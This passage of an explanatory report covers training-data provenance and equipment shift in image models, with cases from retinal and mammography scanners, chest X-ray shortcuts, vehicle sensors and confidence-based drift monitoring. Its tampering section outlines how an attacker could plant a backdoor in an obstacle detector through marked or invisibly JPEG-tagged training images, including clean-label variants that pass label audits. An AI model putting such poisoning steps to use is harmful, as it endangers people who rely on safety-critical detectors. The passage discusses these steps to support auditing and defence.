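| *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) | Research on education data | 116 of 172 open datasets (67.4%) came from earlier publications |
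| *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) | Recommender systems | Papers used 2.9 datasets on average, with use concentrated on a few |

*DataFinder* also found that nearly half of the robotics papers in its sample used KITTI, the dataset with the "don't care" regions. Companies may rely more on their own recordings than researchers do, but two suppliers who both start from KITTI could inherit the same blind spot.

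Popular datasets also exist in many versions. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) counted 876 datasets on Hugging Face with "imagenet" in their names. A record that lists only "ImageNet" does not identify the files a developer used.

### Tampering

The faults described so far have innocent explanations, but someone could create similar ones on purpose. An attacker who deleted the labels of a few hundred pedestrians would leave a dataset much like the one from Udacity. Without the original files and a list of everyone who could change them, an auditor can find the missing labels but cannot tell whether someone removed them deliberately.

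A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds a small mark, such as a coloured square, to some training images of obstacles and labels them "clear". The detector learns to associate the mark with that label, so it works normally on ordinary images but fails when the mark appears. Researchers have planted such backdoors in image classifiers, including traffic-sign classifiers, by altering a small part of the training data. Some versions leave every label correct, so a label audit would not expose them.

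An attacker could instead mark the chosen images invisibly by saving them with a particular JPEG setting, which networks can also learn to link to an answer.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures can reveal later changes to a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file to a short code, and changing a single pixel in an image produces an unrelated code. To sign a file, its maker processes the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key.

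| Record | What a successful check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | The file matches the one that someone hashed | Who made the hash, and whether files are missing |
| Hash of the complete file list, with each file's hash | Nobody has since added, removed or changed a file | Who made the list |
| Maker's signature on that list | Someone with the maker's key approved it | Whether the labels and stated settings are true |
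| Signature made inside the camera | A device with that key signed the image | Whether the scene was real |

None of these checks can detect a change made before the file was hashed or signed. A thief with the secret key can also sign false files. Even a genuine signature from a camera is weak evidence of what was in front of it. In the laboratory tests with rephotographed pictures, such a camera would have signed photographs of paper prints just as it would photographs of real objects.

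Ordinary processing, such as resizing or compression, also changes an image's hash. To keep the chain intact, the developer has to record the hash before and after each step, along with the software and settings, so that an auditor can repeat the step and compare the results. Perceptual hashes avoid this problem but cannot replace cryptographic ones, because a hash based on a low-resolution copy of an image would probably not change if someone added a small mark.

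A test set that the developer's staff recorded with the product's camera would help reveal deleted labels, because a detector that had learned to ignore pedestrians would miss some of them. It would probably not reveal a backdoor, since none of its images would contain the attacker's mark. Assessing the risk of a backdoor depends much more on knowing who handled the training data.

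## Equipment changes and failures in deployed systems

Hospitals have the best records of what happens when a trained model receives images from different equipment. They keep the images, record which machine took each one, and often learn later whether the patient was ill. This evidence is hard to interpret because other things usually change along with the equipment. A clinic with a new scanner may also have different patients, staff and rules. Most of the studies also ran their models on stored images, so they show what a model would have recommended but not whether any patient was harmed.

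### A second retinal scanner

Optical coherence tomography uses near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional image of the retina. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe a system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that recommends how urgently a patient needs treatment. It works in two stages:

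1. A segmentation network turns the scan into a map with 15 classes, which include tissues, signs of disease and image faults.
2. A classification network reads only the map and chooses one of four referral decisions.

The team trained the first stage on 877 hand-labelled scans from Topcon scanners and the second stage on maps of 14,884 scans. They then tried scanners from two other manufacturers.

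| Scanner | Test scans | Wrong referrals at first | After retraining the first stage | Labelled scans added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (original) | 997 | 5.5% | Not needed | None |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 3.4% | 152 |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 9.8% | 6 |

Retraining reduced wrong referrals on the 116 Spectralis scans from 54 to 4. The patients, the scans and the second stage were the same both times, so the gain must have come from the first stage. The comparison between Topcon and Spectralis is weaker because the two scanners served different patients. With only four errors in 116 scans, the true error rate on Spectralis could also plausibly be from about 1% to 9%, so the result does not show that the system works better on Spectralis than on Topcon.

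The paper calls the tissue map device-independent. This applies to the second stage, which needed no new referral decisions, but the first stage had to learn what each tissue looks like in images from the new scanner.

The failure was also easy to notice because the system runs five copies of the segmentation network, and these produced very different maps of the same Spectralis scan until the team retrained them. A clinic could use such disagreement as a warning without knowing any patient's diagnosis.

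### One breast screening model on three machines

Breast-screening models score each mammogram, and a threshold determines which women the model would call back for more tests. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, first with one threshold for all machines and then with a separate one for each. The cancers in the table are those that radiologists found at screening and those diagnosed within a year of a clear result.

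| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Cancers flagged with a shared threshold of 23 | 67 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 23 of 35 |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers flagged with the separate threshold | 65 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 27 of 35 |
| Mammograms flagged with the separate threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

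With the shared threshold, the model missed a third of the cancers imaged on the Philips machines. The model's licence covered all three machines, and neither the screening programme nor its radiologists had known that its scores differed between them.

Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machines remained poor even with a separate threshold, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the difference in scores. The threshold they used for Philips flagged fewer mammograms than the thresholds for the other machines, and a lower one might have found more cancers. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips, against 86.8% and 87.7% on the other two, and this difference is well within the margin of error. The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which makes all three look slightly better than they would in later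 use.

Comparing the model with radiologists is also difficult, because 115 of the 130 cancers are in the data only because radiologists found them.

The likely cause is missing training data. An executive at iCAD, the model's maker, told the team that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Blum and colleagues also mention image processing and breast positioning as possible causes. A provenance record for the training set would help narrow down the cause.

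Some models transfer much better. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's sensitivity ranged only from 76.9% to 79.9% across Hologic, GE and Siemens scanners in a British region, and its specificity from 89.2% to 89.9%. A new manufacturer therefore does not always cause a problem, and an assessor needs results for the particular model and machine.

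### Seven years between tuning and use

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model in live use. It processed 9,266 new cases at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without influencing any decision about a patient. The team had set the model's thresholds using older images, mostly from 2016.

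The model immediately flagged too many women. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds.

| | Model, first threshold | First human reader, same period | Model, second threshold | First human reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the model to call back at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. Service 1 narrowly met that target, while service 2 missed it by more than three points. The model's ability to rank cancers above healthy cases had barely changed, so the problem was mostly where the threshold was set.

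New machines were probably one cause. In the same team's test on 115,973 older cases, the model called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on the older one, a rise of about 70% (described elsewhere in the paper as a doubling). Human readers had also become more selective by 2023, and the share of women with cancer differed between the two periods. The study cannot show how much each change contributed.

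A software upgrade can cause a model to fail even when the machine stays the same. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an upgrade to image processing software made a model call back about four times as many women, although people could hardly see the difference in the images. Adjusting the model's threshold brought the callback rate back to normal.

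Such differences are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems and found seven models of machine, each with two to seven versions of the workstation software and three to ten versions or settings of image processing. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose. The researchers did not run a machine learning model on the images, so their audit cannot show how many cancers one would miss.

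The audit also shows that provenance records are hard to compare because manufacturers store their processing settings in different parts of the image file. Hologic puts up to 145 separate values into one field. A developer who wants to group old images by processing version must first learn each manufacturer's format.

### Models that recognise the hospital

A model can also fail at a new hospital because it learned to recognise the hospital that supplied its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

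AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A rule that ignored the content of the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

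Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied heavily on the metal markers that staff place beside the patient to show left and right, but most parts of the image were each enough to identify the hospital.

In a study by Zech and colleagues, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The wards used portable Konica Minolta machines. The emergency department used Fujifilm machines, and the archive stored their images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could use the machine as a clue to pneumonia even within one hospital.

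To test whether a model would use such a clue, the team built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
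| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model's score on the internal test rose as the link between hospital and disease grew stronger. This agrees with the experiments that tied JPEG settings to ImageNet classes. The harm to performance on the Indiana images is less certain, since only 39 of them showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

Pooling data from the two hospitals may have improved performance in Indiana. The model trained on all their images scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for models trained on one hospital each. Its internal score of 0.931 still overestimated how well it would do in Indiana. The hospitals also labelled pneumonia differently, and the Indiana patients were all outpatients, so equipment cannot explain every difference in the scores.

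### COVID-19 models that relied on the source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained many models on collections in which all positive X-rays came from one source and all negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images, mostly taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Models trained on it did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

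The team then altered individual images to find out what the models used:

- They swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280.
- They moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they usually appeared in the positive images. The odds rose about 700-fold.

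Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These are single examples, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that a marker outside the lungs could reverse the answer.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models lost as much performance at the new hospitals, and so did models tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Training on the Valencian images instead did not solve the problem, although they all came from the same region. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

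A test at another hospital can miss this kind of shortcut. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model that relied on it would have kept some of its score in the external test. Differences between hospitals do not always create a shortcut, however. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) searched four collections for links between COVID-19 and image sharpness or contrast. It found both links in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals curated.

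### New sensors on road vehicles

There is much less evidence from road vehicles, and it comes mainly from companies' own announcements. In August 2024 Waymo presented its sixth-generation robotaxi hardware, which has 13 cameras and four lidars, down from 29 and five. The company expected the new system to begin driving without a human in about half the usual time because of its experience with earlier generations. This suggests that much of the older data and software remained useful, but the announcement did not include error rates for an old model on the new sensors.

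Tesla began fitting its cars with higher-resolution cameras and a new computer in 2023. The release notes for version 13 of its driver assistance software, from late 2024, list full-resolution video and networks built for the new hardware as new features. Earlier versions apparently did not use all the detail these cameras recorded. The notes also list 4.2 times as much training data and five times as much training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of any improvement came from the cameras.

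Neither company's statement includes a crossed test like those with simulated cars.

It is unclear whether any crash investigation or vehicle recall has explicitly identified a mismatch between training data and sensors as a cause. Waymo's June 2024 recall, after a robotaxi hit a telephone pole, had other causes. The software underestimated the damage from hitting the pole, and the map did not include the edge of the road.

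A car can fail to recognise an obstacle for many reasons, so a miss alone would not establish a mismatch between the model's training data and the car's camera. Investigators would need the recorded images, the exact version of the model and the provenance of its training data. They would then have to check whether the model recognises the same kind of obstacle in images from the original camera.

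### Comparing confidence scores

An operator often cannot wait for the right answers before checking a model. In the London trial, Kelly and colleagues watched the call-back rate because they did not yet have the follow-up results. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, propose a more general test that needs no labels and no access to the inside of the network:

1. While an expert confirms that conditions are normal, the operator records the model's confidence in its answer for each of a set of reference images.
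2. In service, the operator records the confidences for a new batch of images.
3. For every confidence level, software compares the share of images at or below that level in the two sets. The largest gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
4. If the gap exceeds a limit, the software raises an alarm.

When the reference set is much larger than the batch, the limit is approximately

√(−ln(α/2) / (2m))

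where m is the number of images in the batch and α is the chance of a false alarm. If the operator accepts a 1% chance, the limit is about 5 percentage points for a batch of 1,000 images and 16 for a batch of 100. Suppose 30% of the reference images have a confidence below 0.8, and the share rises to 40% after a firmware update. A batch of 1,000 would usually reveal this, but a batch of 100 usually would not.

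The test would have detected the difference between the Swiss mammography machines. About 53% of the Philips mammograms scored 3 or less, compared with at most 25% of the Siemens ones. With a gap of at least 28 percentage points, a batch of 100 mammograms would trigger the alarm almost every time.

Sun and Lampert tested five image classifiers on ten kinds of animal missing from their training data, and on video frames. With batches of 1,000 images and a 1% false alarm rate, the KS(conf) test detected the change every time. Simpler tests that looked for a fall in average confidence failed in several cases. For example, the classifiers' average confidence was higher than usual on pictures of bobcats, even though they had no "bobcat" label.

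They also simulated camera faults by altering photographs.

| Simulated fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Blur | Reliably detected for all five networks |
| Half the normal brightness | Detected for four networks, but not for NASNetAlarge, the most accurate |
| Slight random noise | Undetected for two networks, even with large batches |
| Image upside down or on its side | Easily detected for all five |
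| Left and right reversed | Undetected for all five |

Some of these blind spots may be harmless, since a network whose confidence does not change may still give the right answers. But on a railway, if a faulty setting mirrored the image, the detector would still find a person and the train's system might locate that person on the wrong track.

### Limits of monitoring

The false alarm rate holds only if the images are drawn independently from normal conditions. Consecutive video frames are not independent, and a tunnel could trigger the alarm even though nothing is wrong. The operator would have to sample images from many journeys and keep separate references for day, night and bad weather. The test can therefore detect a replaced camera or changed firmware within days, but it is far too slow to detect mud that has just covered a lens.

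Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, an hourly test raises one about every four days. Lowering the rate to 0.01% reduces this to about one every 14 months and raises the limit for a batch of 1,000 from 5 points to only 7.

KS(conf) was also designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector that misses a person produces no box or confidence score for that person. A developer could instead monitor the highest confidence score in each frame, but would have to re-measure how well the test works.

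Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a model can handle unfamiliar images safely and fail on familiar ones. For example, a detector may find every person in snow, even if it was never trained on snowy images, and miss someone on an ordinary evening. They therefore recommend judging safety monitors by how many of the model's wrong answers they catch, and testing them separately against each kind of threat, including unknown objects, sensor faults, changes in weather or light, familiar objects with an unusual appearance, and deliberate attacks.

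Their survey also distinguishes between monitors that examine the incoming image, the network's internal values or the network's output. KS(conf) uses only the output. A monitor that examines the image could detect the reduced brightness that left NASNetAlarge's confidence unchanged, but it might also raise a false alarm whenever the light dims at sunset.

Detecting a change is useful only if the operator can respond safely. A screening clinic can return to two human readers while engineers adjust the threshold. A driverless train has to slow down or stop, so its operator will tolerate far fewer false alarms. To find out whether the model has begun to miss more people or cancers, the operator still has to label a sample of the new images and count the misses. The sample must include enough difficult cases for a rise to be noticeable, and these can take a long time to collect. In the London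 trial, two months of screening at 12 sites found only 73 cancers.
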